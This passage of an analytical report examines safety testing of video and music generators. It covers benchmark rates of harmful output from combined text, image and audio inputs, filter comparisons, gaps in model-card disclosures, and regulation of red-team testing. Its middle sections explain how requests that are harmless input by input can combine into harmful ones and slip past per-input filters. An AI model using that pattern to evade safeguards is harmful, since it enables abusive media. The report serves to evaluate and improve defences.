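| All four | 36.0% | | |

The overall rate was 34.0%, but the rates for individual combinations differed by a factor of almost 12. Every combination with text did worse than every combination without it. Seedance's filters may be stricter with uploads, or the model may often fail to produce the intended harm unless someone describes it. The mix of attack methods also varied between combinations, which may explain some of the differences.

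The number of refusals would help tell a good filter from a model that did not follow the request. The four generators produced 32,592 videos for the experts to judge. If the other three models answered every request they received, Seedance must have refused more than a third of its 11,024 requests. More than half of the videos it produced would then have been harmful.

The benchmark also records which inputs are harmful on their own. In 1,450 requests (13%), each input is harmless alone and only the combination is harmful. Another 7,224 mix harmful and harmless material, and in the remaining 2,350 every input is harmful. The company should publish separate results for these groups, because a filter that checks one input at a time could do well on the last group and still miss the first.

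Each harmful combination also needs a harmless counterpart, which the benchmark by Ma and colleagues lacked. A tester could use one photograph to request both a wave and an insulting gesture, then pair one instruction with a photograph of friends and with a photograph of politicians. A filter that refuses all four requests is reacting to the photograph or the words rather than to their combination.

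Jiang and colleagues' own filter, PerceptGuard, detected 86.1% of the benchmark's harmful requests, compared with 71.5% for GuardReasoner-Omni, an existing filter that can also read all four kinds of input. The benchmark contains no legitimate requests, so this score does not penalise a filter for refusing them. On 24 other sets of requests, with a measure that also counts false alarms, PerceptGuard's lead was 2.8 points instead of 14.6.

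The judge has to watch the whole clip with sound to catch harm that no single frame shows. Google's automated check for Veo examines the text and video together. Google's example is the caption "image of a pig", which is harmless alone but harmful when paired with a video of a person from a marginalised group.

Testing video also costs much more than testing songs. At 30 cents a second, 300 ten-second clips for each of the 11 combinations would cost $9,900. The same number of songs at two cents each would cost $66. The company could start with a smaller test of every combination, then spend most of its budget on those that fail or that users choose most often.

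### What Google and ByteDance have published

A buyer or regulator who wanted to check such a plan would look at the model card. Google's cards describe a sensible process but give few results. OpenAI published percentages for six categories of content in Sora 2, but none of the three Google cards below includes such figures.

| Model and date | Safety tests described | Results published |
|---|---|---|
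| Veo 3, May 2025 | Development tests, separate assurance tests, red teaming | Google found violations and fixed specific problems before launch |
| Lyria 3, March 2026 | Automated and human tests, red teaming by a separate team | Better audio and closer adherence to prompts than Lyria 2 |
| Gemini Omni Flash, May 2026 | Human and automated red teaming | No safety rates; Google restricted speech editing |
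| Seedance 2.0, April 2026 | A "structured safety assessment framework" | Detailed scores for quality |

Google describes tests for harmful content without giving their size, and it reports no test for copied or memorised material in its three model cards. It gives more detail about its bias test, in which it generated 16 videos for each of 140 professions (2,240 in total) and found that Veo 3 tended to show people with lighter skin when the prompt did not mention race. It could report a memorisation test in similar detail by giving the number of songs or videos tested, attempts made and copies found.

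Some of Google's reassurance about Veo 3 depended on the model's weaknesses. The *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) says that the model could make deepfakes, but worse ones than specialised tools could. The longer technical report also mentions poor written text and a tendency towards dramatic camera angles, which made realistic videos for blackmail harder to produce. Engineers will try to fix these weaknesses in the next version, so Google cannot apply the same conclusions to it without new tests.

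ByteDance measured the quality of Seedance 2.0 in far more detail. According to *Seedance 2.0*, experts rated its movement as at least usable in 97.55% of videos made from text. Some of the quality tests could also serve as safety tests. For example, ByteDance asked people to distinguish Seedance's videos from real ones and used the results to improve how the videos look. The same results would indicate how easily a fake could deceive viewers. *Seedance 2.0* also reports that the model is good at preserving a person's appearance and voice from reference files, which is a risk when the person has not agreed.

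Each model card describes a particular version of a system. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists an update for Veo 3 in January 2026, a card for Lyria 3.5 in July and one for Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash in November. A useful card would include the previous version's results on the same tests, so that readers could tell whether safety had kept up with quality.

### What official guidance asks for, and what the law permits

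None of the main official guidance sets a failure rate or sample size for testing whether a system copies songs. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, comes closest. Companies that sign its copyright chapter commit to proportionate technical safeguards against outputs that unlawfully reproduce training material, and to banning infringing uses in their terms. The code is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Google and OpenAI signed it, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

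That chapter includes much of the test plan, such as deciding in advance what risk is acceptable and having the system evaluated independently. However, it applies only to the most capable models, those that could pose risks across society. It probably would not apply to an ordinary song generator, which may not even count as a general-purpose model, since the European Commission's guidelines exclude models that can do only a narrow range of tasks. The guidelines list text-to-video generation as one sign of a general-purpose model, so a large video generator is more likely to be covered.

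NIST's profile is also voluntary. It lists intellectual property and abusive content among 12 risks of generative AI and suggests red teaming and regular monitoring, but lets each organisation choose its own thresholds. A company that follows the profile still has to justify a threshold such as one copy in 950 songs.

Sexual images of children need different treatment, because a tester who generates one may commit a crime. British law prohibits making or possessing such images even if they are artificial, with no general exemption for good intentions. In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to check whether models can produce this material. The government said the change would also allow tests for extreme pornography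 and intimate images made without consent.

A company should not try to generate the images without authorisation, but it can still lawfully test some of its safeguards. It can measure how well its software recognises children in ordinary photographs, as OpenAI did for the first Sora, and check separately whether the service refuses sexual content involving adults. Authorised testing is needed because these separate tests cannot show how the safeguards perform together.
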